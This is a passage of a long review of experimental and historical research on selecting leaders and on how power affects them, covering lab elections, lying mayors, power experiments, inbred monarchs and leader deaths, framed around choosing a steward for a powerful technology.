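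Markussen and Tyran mainly blame pretenders, meaning students who gave all 20 points when voters could see them and then chose to keep all 60 as leader. Of the 97 students who would have kept everything, 26 were pretenders. Fifteen were in the main version, and nine of those won, when about five would have won by chance. So roughly one group in five handed its money to a pretender. Few students switched like this at other times, with only four going from giving everything in the first round to giving nothing in the second.

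Selfish students who pretended to be generous gave up 10 points in the observed round, and their extra chance of winning just about made up for the loss. Selfish students who gave only a little did worse than both the pretenders and the openly selfish, because small gifts won too few votes to recover the points they gave away.

A student's generosity in the observed round predicted their generosity as leader with a validity of about 0.24, well below the 0.42 of a structured job interview. What students gave before they knew about the election seems to have predicted it better. Markussen and Tyran calculated that if each group had elected whoever gave the most in those early rounds, the leaders would have shared 15 percentage points more than the others.

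Their paper also contains a simple model in which public-spirited people always share everything and selfish people pretend whenever it pays. Its formulas give the chance that a group of three ends up with a public-spirited leader:

| Share of people who are public-spirited | Leader drawn by lot | Elected leader, if selfish people can pretend | Elected leader, if nobody pretends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
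| 18% | 18% | 20% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% | 61% | 78% |

When good candidates are rare, pretenders remove almost all of voting's advantage over a lottery. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a steward, because the qualities a steward needs are probably much rarer than willingness to share 60 points. The model doesn't fit the students exactly, though. If 18 per cent of people are public-spirited, it implies that about 86 per cent of the selfish would pretend, but only 27 per cent of the selfish students did. The main version of the experiment also had only 42 elections, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from voting.

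Other laboratory elections have had better results. Markussen and Tyran describe one by Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011), in which voters saw what candidates had given before anyone knew there would be an election, and leaders had to face the voters again. Those leaders were quite generous. In another, by Corazzini and colleagues (2014), candidates who had made campaign promises shared more than randomly chosen leaders did, even though the promises weren't binding, perhaps because they would have felt guilty about breaking them. So voters can choose well when they see how candidates behaved before expecting an election, and promises or the prospect of re-election may improve the winners' behaviour. But people who hope to hold important positions usually know years ahead that others will examine their past.

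The students took home an average of 78 kroner (about 16 dollars, by the paper's conversion), and a leader who kept everything gained 30 kroner by doing so. The experiment therefore shows that some people will fake generosity for such a small sum. It can't show how many would do so for control of a powerful technology, or whether reporters and rivals with years to investigate would catch them. First-year economics students may also be unusually selfish or unusually good at spotting a profitable trick, so the 42 per cent figure is a poor guide to people in general. This matters less for the comparison between elected and random leaders, since both came from the same pool of students.

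### Faces and confidence

In 2005 the psychologist Alexander Todorov and colleagues published evidence that real elections follow how competent the candidates look, which is much less relevant than the evidence the Copenhagen voters had. The researchers showed people photographs of the winner and the runner-up in American congressional races and asked which looked more competent. They ignored the answer of anyone who recognised either face.

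The more competent-looking candidate won 71.6 per cent of 95 Senate races and 66.8 per cent of 600 races for the House of Representatives. Guessing would pick the winner about 50 per cent of the time. People who saw each pair of faces for only one second still picked the winner in 67.6 per cent of Senate races. How honest or likeable a face looked didn't predict the result.

Voters who want competent leaders may be mistakenly judging competence from candidates' faces. Todorov and colleagues knew of no good evidence that people can read character from faces. They mentioned that Charles Darwin nearly missed his voyage on the Beagle because the captain doubted that anyone with a nose like his could have enough energy and determination.

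Strong parties may recruit candidates who look competent, so the study doesn't prove that faces decided these races. Other information also seems to weaken the effect of faces. How competent the candidates looked correlated at 0.83 with pretend votes cast using only the photographs, but at 0.56 with the real margins of victory. Faces probably matter most when voters know little else about the candidates, as most people would if they had to choose among experts in an unfamiliar technology.

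*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of earlier studies of narcissists, people with an inflated sense of their own importance who want others to admire them. It separated becoming a leader from leading well, which earlier research had often mixed together. Narcissists were also more likely to become leaders, apparently because they tend to be outgoing and groups favour outgoing people. But on average they were no more effective as leaders. They rated themselves as more effective, but the people who observed them did not.

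Leaders with moderate narcissism did better than those with very little or a great deal, a pattern the average does not show. So a rule that excluded everyone with a high opinion of themselves would lose some good leaders. In an interview with the Illinois News Bureau, Grijalva suggested that a narcissistic leader might need subordinates confident enough to earn respect but deferential enough to show "unwavering admiration". Such subordinates may keep the office running smoothly, but they would be poor at telling a steward she was wrong.

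### Spanish mayors and a coin

Researchers can rarely test the honesty of people who already hold office. In *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, Janezic and Gallego (2020) tested 816 Spanish mayors. They asked the mayors how much they wanted a detailed report of the survey's results, and at the end of the survey told each mayor to toss a coin. Only those who reported heads would get the report, and nobody could check the result of the toss.

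About two-thirds of the mayors reported heads, though only about half should have seen it. If no mayor who saw heads reported tails, roughly one in six lied, or a third of those whose coins came up tails. The method can compare groups even though it can't identify individual liars. Janezic and Gallego found that mayors from the two major parties lied more than other mayors, while men and women lied about equally often.

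It isn't clear whether mayors are less honest than other people. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined data from 90 broadly similar experiments in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019) and concluded that people "lie surprisingly little", partly because they want to be honest and partly because they want to appear honest. To compare mayors with other people properly, researchers would need to repeat the coin toss with ordinary Spaniards, offering a report they wanted as much as the mayors wanted theirs.

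Janezic and Gallego also found that mayors who reported heads were more likely to win re-election, by about 8 percentage points. The gap between liars and honest mayors could be twice that. If a third of all mayors were willing to lie, they would make up only half of those who reported heads, and the rest would be honest mayors whose coins landed heads.

The result is fragile because it counts mayors who didn't run again as having lost. A critic who reanalysed the data found a gap of about 6 points among the 627 mayors who did run, too small to rule out chance. Dishonest mayors may have been somewhat keener to stay in office without being any more popular with voters. On this evidence, voters don't seem to punish dishonesty much, though it isn't clear that they reward it.

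### Who wants the job

Keenness to lead may itself be a warning sign. The economists Sebastian Fehrler, Urs Fischbacher and Maik Schneider tested this in a laboratory election with 308 people, described in the University of Bath's *Candidates who lie more likely to win elections* (2020). Candidates first chose how much to invest in winning their party's nomination, and those who invested the most were the most likely to get it. The nominees then promised money to the voters, and the winner decided how much to give them.

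The candidates who invested the most in getting nominated broke their promises by the most. A likely reason, as in Caselli and Morelli's model, is that office is worth more to dishonest people, who in this case could promise a lot and pay out little. When the experimenters made the first stage transparent, candidates who invested more no longer broke their promises by more. An easy precaution when choosing a steward may therefore be to publish what every candidate spent, and whom they lobbied, to get onto the list.

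People also select themselves for less prestigious public jobs. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2013), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students in Bangalore, India, roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. An honest student would report a total of about 147, so a much higher total probably meant cheating. Students who seemed to cheat more were more likely to want a government job.

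Hanna and Wang gave the same task to government nurses and found that those who seemed to cheat on it were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. People's behavior in experiments with small stakes can therefore be useful evidence of how they behave in a real job, at least when the temptation is similar.

In Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2015) used a dice game to measure students' honesty and found the opposite pattern. The more honest students were more likely to want to work for the state. The less honest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs.

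Differences in what public jobs offer could explain both results. Suppose a private job pays £50,000 and a government job pays £40,000. If officials can collect £20,000 a year in bribes, a dishonest graduate earns more in government, while an honest one takes a pay cut. If bribery is impossible, both would earn £10,000 less in government, so government jobs attract mainly people who care about the work. Barfort and colleagues concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

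India and Denmark differ in many other ways, and both studies asked students what they wanted to do, which isn't always what they end up doing. But if the explanation is right, checks improve the pool of applicants and restrain whoever gets the job. Strict limits on what a steward could gain from a transformative technology might therefore attract more honest people than appeals to their sense of duty would.

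### Choosing by lot

Charm and lobbying can't influence a lottery. The Copenhagen students would also have lost very little by using one, since their elected leaders hardly differed from randomly chosen ones.

Alexander Haslam and colleagues (1998), in *Inspecting the Emperor's Clothes*, found that small groups did better on a survival exercise when their leader was chosen at random than when the leader came through a systematic selection process. In the exercise, members imagine that they are stranded somewhere dangerous and rank a list of objects by usefulness. Researchers score the answers against experts' rankings. Haslam and colleagues suggested that picking out one member as the best can weaken the others' sense that they are all working on the problem together.

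However, the exercise suits a lottery because it is short, chairing it takes little skill, and the leader has nothing to steal. Running a hospital takes abilities that most people drawn at random would lack, which is why modern supporters of lotteries usually want to combine them with another form of selection, as some historical republics did.

Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh, Katja Rost and Thomas Ehrmann (2020) tested a combination of this kind in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* Some participants became leaders by winning a competition, and others were chosen by lottery from those who had done well in one. Overconfident people showed more hubris as leaders when they had won outright than when they had been chosen by lottery. An outright winner can attribute the result to merit, but a leader chosen by lottery knows that the others on the shortlist might have done just as well. The experiment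 was too brief to show whether such modesty would last through years in office.

The Copenhagen elections offer slight evidence of the same thing. Among students in the main version who had been equally generous in the observed round, each extra puzzle solved went with sharing about 1.4 fewer of the 60 points as leader. The effect was only weakly significant, but Markussen and Tyran suspect that a high score made some students feel entitled to the money. They cite a 1994 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which people gave away less of a sum when a good quiz score had earned them the right to divide it.

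A lottery among qualified candidates also makes it less profitable to fake public spirit. Suppose an office is worth £1 million to a selfish man. If a convincing show of public spirit would raise his chance of winning an election from zero to one in two, he would be willing to spend up to £500,000 on it. If the show only got him into a draw with 19 other people, he would spend no more than £50,000.

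But a leader chosen by lot is, on average, no better than the people in the draw. Somebody also has to decide who qualifies, and pretenders would concentrate their efforts on that decision.

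## Experiments on what power does to people

Choosing a steward well achieves little if power then makes that person worse. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". People use the remark to mean three different things. Suppose a woman volunteers as treasurer of a sailing club, and three years later £8,000 is missing.

- Power may have changed her. She was honest when she started, and having sole charge of the money made her less so.
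- Power may have revealed her. She would always have taken money if she thought nobody would notice, but had never had the chance.
- Power may have attracted her. She wanted the job because she knew that nobody checked the accounts.

The best precaution depends on the explanation. If the job changes people, the club should replace its treasurer every year. If the job reveals what people were already like, the club could first test candidates by having them manage the raffle money. If the job attracts the wrong people, the club should ask somebody who hasn't volunteered. All three explanations could be partly true.

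Experimenters can give people power at random to rule out the explanation that dishonest people are more likely to seek it. It is harder to tell whether power changes people or reveals the character they already had, because a treasurer might steal in either case. Measuring people's honesty beforehand helps. If power only reveals character, people who were honest before they had it should mostly stay honest.

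### Supervisors and guards

*Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (MacLellan, 2013) describes an early experiment on power that the psychologist David Kipnis ran in 1972. Twenty-eight business students supervised workers in a simulated company, and half of the students could give raises, cut pay or transfer workers. These students relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence the workers, or 16 per cent. The other students, who had no other means of influence, relied on persuasion every time.

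The students' opinions of their workers are more informative. Supervisors with powers rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence the workers, the lower the ratings were. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to say that the workers' effort came from the workers' own motivation. Only 5 of the 14 supervisors with powers (35 per cent) wanted to meet a worker for a drink afterwards, compared with 11 of the 14 without (79 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

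Kipnis's results suggest that power could distort a steward's judgement without making her greedy. A manager who has offered a raise can't easily tell whether the worker would have tried hard anyway, so she may come to think that people work only when she makes them.

MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's 1972 experiment, so ran a pilot with seven students, who sent emails to imaginary workers solving Sudoku puzzles. Only two of the students' 28 attempts to influence the workers included a threat of punishment, one by a student with powers and one by a student without. MacLellan thought that norms of management might have changed since 1972. But all four students with powers offered raises, which Kipnis would have counted as using power, and seven people are too few to show much.

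Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment at Stanford University in 1971 is more famous and harder to interpret. He randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and the guards refused to let prisoners use the toilets and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned fourteen. But the students may have been acting as they believed real guards and prisoners would. Psychologists call it a demand effect when people guess what an experiment is about and do what seems expected of them.

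### Real power over real money

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tried to avoid demand effects by giving people actual power over money without mentioning power. It used the definition in *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014), which says people have power to the extent that they have the discretion and the means to impose their will on others. So a leader has more power if she has more options or more followers.

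In their first experiment they randomly appointed 162 Swiss business students as leaders, with either one follower or three. Each leader made a single choice, and everyone received money for the points. Half the options cost the group points overall:

| Leader's choice | Leader gets | One follower gets | Or each of three followers gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
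| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (available to some leaders) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the design with the same points and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The next table shows the share who chose a selfish or very selfish option. The first results column comes from a statistical model fitted to the choices, and the second is a simple count.

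| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Giving leaders an extra selfish option made them more selfish in both experiments, but giving them more followers did so only in the first. Even there, the effect of followers is hard to interpret, because the selfish option took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, and a leader might reasonably feel less bad about each person's smaller loss.

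Whether the extra option changed anybody depends on how guilt works. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a formula that amounts to this:

satisfaction = money received − c × (amount taken beyond what others accept)

Here c is the guilt a leader feels for each extra point, and they argue that power lowers it. Suppose a leader's c is 1.2. She turns down the selfish option because its 50 extra points would bring 60 points' worth of guilt. She should also turn down the very selfish option, because its 150 extra points would bring 180 points' worth. If she accepts it, then under this model her c must have fallen, so power has changed her. But people may feel almost as guilty about taking 50 extra points as about taking 150. In that case the larger gain explains her choice, and power hasn't changed her.

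### Whether honest people hold out

A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to separating these explanations, because they measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire some weeks beforehand and then followed leaders over time. On the day of the experiment, the students said what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent endorsed the default, 16 per cent the generous option and 3 per cent the selfish one, and the experimenters told everyone these results.

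The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, starting with one follower and three options. After the fifth decision, 72 leaders chosen at random got two more followers, and after the tenth they also got the very selfish option. Among leaders who had said that selfishness was irresponsible, 44 of the 94 whose power stayed the same avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 13 of the 67 whose power grew. Even a small amount of unchecked power was therefore enough for more than half of the low-power leaders to break their own stated standard at least once.

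Most of the change came with the extra option. The estimated probability that a leader would be selfish in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent with the extra followers, a rise that could be due to chance, and then to 39 per cent with the extra option. This fits Giurge and colleagues' finding that how much leaders could take mattered more than how many people they led.

Students with higher honesty scores were less selfish at the start, but as their power grew, they became more selfish at about the same rate as everyone else. This counts against the idea that power only reveals character, though honest people were still the better choice. The evidence isn't decisive, because students rated their own honesty and only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could have missed a moderate protective effect of honesty.

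The effect of growing power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone in their saliva as in those with low testosterone. That result would need repeating before anyone used it to choose leaders.

People who break their own standards may change them afterwards. *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, a 2012 paper by Rustichini and Villeval whose abstract appears in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, asked people what would be fair in three games. A week later, the participants played the games for money and then answered the questions again. Their principles shifted to fit the role they had been given and the choices they had made. A steward who did the same could break a promise and sincerely believe she had kept it.

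Giurge and colleagues tested whether power changes moral reasoning itself. After learning how much power they had, but before dividing the money, leaders considered three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose. They ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and their score was the percentage that reflected general principles such as justice and the collective good. Leaders with one follower averaged 39, and leaders with three scored about 7 points lower. Extra options had no clear effect on the scores.

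So one kind of power lowered leaders' moral reasoning and the other made them more selfish, but neither did both. The researchers found some signs that poorer reasoning led to selfish choices, but these disappeared in several of their checks. The effect of extra options also lost statistical significance when they added back about a dozen leaders whose sessions had been too small to guarantee anonymity. The researchers suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can tell who their followers are. That would be worrying in a steward, who would never meet most of the people she decided for, but a dozen leaders are too few to establish it.

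### When power makes people behave better

In other studies, the effect of power depends on who has it. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, examined moral identity, roughly how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfishness among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

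In an earlier experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, which MacLellan also describes, people divided work between themselves and others who weren't there. Those who saw relationships mainly as exchanges gave more of the work to the others, while those who felt responsible for others took more of it themselves.

These studies support the view that power reveals character, and they are hard to reconcile with the results from the Swiss students, whose honesty didn't protect them. The results may differ because of what the researchers measured. Somebody can score well for honesty because they don't lie or steal, and still see nothing wrong with taking 370 points when the rules of a game allow it. If so, a society looking for a steward should care less about whether a candidate follows rules than about what she does when the rules permit something harmful.

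What people happen to be thinking about may matter too. Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Power can increase but also decrease cheating*, asked 345 people online to write down three good or three bad thoughts that someone might have about cheating. Everyone then recalled a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them. Finally they searched 20 grids for pairs of numbers that added up to 10, for 20 cents a grid. A fake computer fault "lost" their answers, so they had to report their own scores. On average they claimed this many grids that they hadn't solved:

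| | Recalled having power | Recalled being under someone's power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote good thoughts about cheating | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Wrote bad thoughts about cheating | 2.6 | 4.4 |

Power had no overall effect, but it seemed to make people act more on whatever they had just written. The researchers found the same pattern with word puzzles, and with 308 Greek students who said how likely they were to be unfaithful to a partner. Because the experimenters steered people's thoughts, the results provide little evidence about whether power brings out a person's lasting character. But they do suggest that whoever briefs a steward just before a decision could have a lot of influence.

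Culture may change what people think power is for. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies with 447 people in total from Britain and China, and measured behaviour such as taking bribes. People with power were more corrupt than those without it if they had an individualist outlook, but less corrupt if they had a collectivist one, meaning they gave more weight to the group. The studies averaged only about 110 people each, and Britain and China differ in many other ways. A collectivist steward might also be scrupulous towards her own group and much less so towards outsiders, which would be a serious failing in someone who decides for everybody.

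Responsibility may also help. MacLellan cites a 2001 experiment by Overbeck and Park in which people playing professors remembered more details of an email exchange than people playing students. One explanation is that those in charge felt more responsible for getting things right.

*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* also distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes the antisocial effects to power over others. A steward would, by definition, have a great deal of that power.

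### What four hundred studies add up to

Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University led a much larger review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which combined 1,712 results from 432 manuscripts with 269,534 participants. It tested Keltner and colleagues' (2003) theory that powerful people live with more rewards and fewer restrictions, so they notice opportunities, feel good, think quickly and act freely. According to the theory, people without power face more threats, so they are anxious, careful and restrained.

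The results supported the theory. Power was more strongly linked to boldness than lack of power was to caution, and it affected behaviour mainly through emotion and less through thought. If so, teaching a steward to reason better may help less than its supporters hope, because she could know all the arguments for caution and still feel no need for it.

In March 2026, the W. P. Carey School of Business article *Why power makes people bolder* also reported the conclusion that power magnifies the traits people already have. "Power is like caffeine," Sabey said. The article links power to more helping and speaking up, as well as to more aggression, risk-taking and sexual harassment.

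Power could produce that pattern by making kind people kinder and cruel people crueller, or by making everybody somewhat more helpful and somewhat more aggressive. To tell which is true, researchers need to know what each person was like beforehand, and the review's published summary reports no test of that. Sabey's advice to choose people carefully before giving them power is sensible either way, but the caffeine comparison is weaker evidence for it than one might assume from the number of studies.

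Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, separated the power people have from the power they feel. Across 245 samples, felt power explained behaviour better than actual power did. Holding a powerful position made people bolder if it made them feel powerful, but the position itself also restrained them directly. A steward who always kept in mind how much could go wrong might therefore be more careful than her formal powers suggest. But bold people may simply report feeling more powerful, in which case the feeling explains less than it seems to.

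Researchers also disagree about how power changes people. Mead and colleagues (2018) distinguish between the possibility that power makes people feel entitled to more and the possibility that it makes them think they are better than others. These changes could need different remedies. A fixed salary and audited accounts would limit what an entitled steward could take, but would do little about a steward who no longer thought other people's opinions were worth hearing.

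### Recalled power and invented data

Many experiments on power don't give anyone power but instead use power priming, as Lamprinakos and colleagues did. This usually means asking people to write about a time they had power over someone. The method is cheap and easy to run, but remembering power is a poor substitute for having it. In the online study, people who recalled having power rated their feeling of power at 5.9 out of 9, compared with 4.9 for those who recalled being under someone else's power. Giurge and colleagues point out that writing about power also gives people a strong hint about the purpose of the study.

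Some of the best-known results haven't held up. In a 2006 paper, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people primed to feel powerful were more likely to draw an E on their forehead so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. This suggested that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view, which is part of wise reasoning and would matter a lot in a steward. FORRT's replication database entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one attempt to repeat work from that paper, and it failed. Power may still have this effect, but the 2006 result is not good evidence that it does.

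Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who co-wrote several papers on power, admitted in 2011 that he had fabricated data. His colleagues may have collected the data for some of his papers honestly, but his name on a paper is a good reason to look for independent evidence. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated an experiment from a 2009 paper by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, with 295 participants instead of 113. It partly confirmed the findings about stereotyping but not those about bold behaviour. Researchers still cite papers that Stapel co-wrote as evidence that power leads to cheating.

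A large meta-analysis can't fully correct for weak studies, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Surveys of people in real jobs avoid the problems of priming but bring back the treasurer's third explanation. If bold and cheerful people get promoted, people with power will be bolder on average even if power changes nobody.

### An afternoon of power

In experiments with real power and real money, the best-supported finding is that people take more when they can take more. Two separate teams found this, although one found the effect fragile. Only one experiment supports the idea that honest people get worse at the same rate as others. The evidence that power brings out good character so far comes mostly from studies of people's sense of their own power, and the idea needs testing with leaders who have something to gain.

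Like Kipnis's subjects, the people in the money experiments were nearly all business students. MacLellan cites research in which nurses cooperated more than business and economics students did. Nurses might have resisted temptation better, though it is less clear that their selfishness would have grown more slowly.

No experiment has come close to reproducing years of great power. The leaders in the longer Swiss experiment earned an average of 59 dollars, and Zimbardo's guards were in charge for only six days. Nobody flattered the Swiss leaders, depended on them for a career or brought them only good news. They were anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect and no voters to face. Years in office could therefore make people worse or better than these experiments suggest, and the records of real rulers are better evidence of which happens.

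The Swiss leaders whose power stayed the same were no more selfish in their last five decisions than in their first five, which is mildly reassuring. But a steward's power would grow if the technology kept becoming more capable.

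## Statistical studies of rulers and elected leaders

Historical records follow real rulers through decades in power, but rulers aren't assigned to countries at random. If a country prospers under a clever leader, the leader may have caused the prosperity, or the prosperous country may have produced a clever leader. Researchers have therefore looked for accidents, most usefully births and deaths, that put one person in power instead of another for reasons unrelated to how the country was doing.

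### Monarchs and their family trees

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers 339 reigns in 13 European states from the tenth century to the end of the eighteenth. Most of the monarchs inherited their thrones and so were not chosen for their ability. The study uses ratings that Frederick Adams Woods, an American biology lecturer, compiled from reference books and national histories in the early twentieth century. Woods gave each ruler a plus, a minus or something in between for intellect. He used the same scale to rate how each state fared during the reign, considering its finances, army, trade, farming, law and order, and standing abroad, but not its art or science. He judged 123 rulers clearly capable and 128 clearly incapable, so inheritance gave a country little protection against a bad ruler.

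On average, a state performed 0.62 standard deviations better for each additional standard deviation of its ruler's ability. This correlation may not be causal, because flourishing states may have educated their princes better, or Woods may have rated kings more highly when their countries did well.

To get round this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a town wants to know whether evening classes raise people's pay. Comparing the pay of people who attend and people who don't would be misleading, because keen people are more likely to attend and might earn more anyway. But if the college gives away some places by lottery, winning makes people more likely to attend and shouldn't affect their pay in any other way. If winning raises attendance by 30 percentage points and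 average pay by £300 a year, the classes raise pay by an average of about £1,000 a year for those who attend because they won (£300 ÷ 0.3).

Inbreeding created chance differences between monarchs. Members of royal families married relatives for centuries, which made their children more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. The coefficient of inbreeding is the percentage chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of a brother and sister.

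Carlos II, who became king of Spain in 1665, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.4. His parents were uncle and niece, and earlier marriages between relatives accounted for the rest. He didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who belonged to a different dynasty and became king in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9. Woods considered him efficient and just, and Spain did well under him.

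Across the 238 monarchs with good enough family records, one standard deviation more inbreeding went with 0.314 standard deviations less ability and 0.253 less state performance. The calculation is the same as for the evening class:

effect of ability on performance = −0.253 ÷ −0.314 ≈ 0.8

By the same method, an increase of one standard deviation in a monarch's ability raised a state's territory over a reign by about 16 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 7 to 25) and its urban population by 14 per cent. Incapable and capable monarchs are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on Woods's scale, so the difference between a bad monarch and a good one was very large.

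The method fails if inbreeding was connected to a state's fortunes in some other way. For example, a family in trouble might have married its cousins to keep its allies, and the inbred heir would then have inherited the trouble too. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only inbreeding from marriages before the parents' own, and got similar results. Royal families also probably didn't weigh the risk of inbreeding, since people didn't understand its harm until the twentieth century.

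### Whether historians judged rulers by their results

A historian who knows that Spain collapsed under Carlos II may underrate his intelligence as a result. In *Supplement to History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer tested Woods's ratings by having an assistant rate the rulers again from encyclopedias without using Woods. The assistant agreed with him on 98 of 171 rulers and reached the opposite verdict on 20. When they used the new ratings for both rulers and states, the link between rulers' ability and their states' performance fell from 0.62 to 0.46.

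That shows Woods's ratings weren't eccentric, but encyclopedia writers also know how each reign ended. A better approach is to replace the ratings with measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the monarch, using genealogies to calculate inbreeding and historical maps to measure territory. One standard deviation more inbreeding was associated with about 5 per cent less territory by the end of the reign.

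Ottinger and Voigtländer also shuffled the inbreeding figures at random among each state's monarchs 1,000 times, to see how often chance would produce such a result. Only 2 per cent of the shuffles gave as strong a link with territory, but about 11 per cent did for urban population, so that result is much less secure. Woods's own prejudice ran against the finding, because he believed that marriages between successful royal families produced better rulers.

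So historians' hindsight can't explain the whole effect. It could still bias the estimate that about three-quarters of the effect worked through intelligence, because that estimate relies on people's ratings of intelligence.

### Where parliaments limited the monarch

Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the legal and practical limits on each monarch on a scale of 1 to 7, using the years before the reign began so that monarchs couldn't influence their own scores. Where the limits were weak, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability added about 14 per cent to territory and 16 per cent to urban population. Where the limits were substantial, ability made no detectable difference. In England, abler monarchs had more successful reigns before 1600 but not afterwards, when Parliament fought one king and replaced another.

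This is some of the best evidence for Popper's advice to worry less about who rules and more about limiting the damage they can do. Checks also take away the benefit of an exceptionally good ruler, but the states with limited monarchs don't seem to have lost much as a result. Under rulers of average ability, they gained about as much territory as other states and probably more urban population.

The evidence is thin, though, because only about 5 per cent of the reigns, fewer than twenty, had limits that strong. Without the instrumental variable, the pattern also appears for territory but not for urban population. A different measure gives the finding some support, since the ruler's ability also stopped mattering where a parliament met in at least half of all years.

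Parliaments could limit kings largely because kings needed them to approve taxes. A ruler with another source of money would have had less reason to call a parliament.

### Leaders who died in office

Modern leaders seldom inherit their jobs, and whether they keep them often depends on the economy. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and coups are less common when the economy is growing. This makes it hard to measure a leader's own effect on growth. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which can have political causes.

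For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after. Some changes were large. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent after he died. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent after his death.

Growth swings about for many reasons, so Jones and Olken asked whether the changes after deaths were larger than those countries usually experienced. Their measure, J, averages 1 if leaders make no difference, and it came out at 1.31. They converted this into the effect of one standard deviation of leader quality:

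effect = usual variation in growth × √((J − 1) ÷ years compared) = 6 × √(0.31 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5

The result is in percentage points of annual growth, and it assumes that one leader's quality doesn't predict the next one's. An extra 1.5 points a year would leave an economy about 16 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

The effect came from autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature, which fits the finding about monarchs.

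Checks on leaders are only one possible explanation for why growth changes little when a democratic leader dies. Growth would also change little if democracies kept choosing similar people, even if the office were powerful. Data on leaders' deaths aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters to a society that relies on selecting good leaders.

Jones and Olken also tested Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. If long years in power made leaders worse at running an economy, growth should have improved more after the death of a long-serving leader than after the death of a newer one. It didn't, and the leader's age made no difference either. This is weak evidence about character, because an autocrat can become crueller while the economy grows, but it is mild evidence against the idea that leaders steadily become less competent in office.

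Some visible qualities seem to predict results. Ottinger and Voigtländer report that Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol extended the work on leaders' unplanned departures to the years 1875 to 2004 and found that growth fell particularly sharply when a country lost an educated leader.

### Whether anyone can tell which leaders were good

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, accept that leaders in general matter for economic growth and ask which ones did. They examined about 650 national leaders who had held office for at least three years, adapting a method for rating teachers by their pupils' test scores. They could distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for only about 45 of them, or 7 per cent.

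Most of the difficulty is luck. In the simulations they used to test their method, which they based on realistic figures, leaders differ from one another by 1.5 percentage points of growth a year (one standard deviation) and countries by 1 point, but luck moves growth by 5 points in a typical year. For a leader who serves six years, a simplified version of their formula gives the share of the differences in average growth that reflects the leader:

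1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 1² + 5² ÷ 6) ≈ 0.30

If an economy grows 3 percentage points faster than its neighbours for six years, the best guess is that the leader contributed 0.9 points of that, though the true figure could easily lie between −1.5 and 3.4. Even after twenty years in office, the leader's estimated share of the extra growth is only about half.

People usually judge leaders by how the economy grew while they were in office. In the simulations, judging them this way gave a typical error of 3.2 points, whereas assuming that every leader was equally good gave an error of only 1.5. Easterly and Pennings's method reduced the error to 1.3. On average, leaders who presided over one more point of growth had contributed only 0.18 of a point more themselves. That implies a validity of about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18), the same as for a structured job interview.

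This doesn't contradict Jones and Olken. Someone who tosses every coin in a large bag a few times may be able to show that some are biased without being able to tell which.

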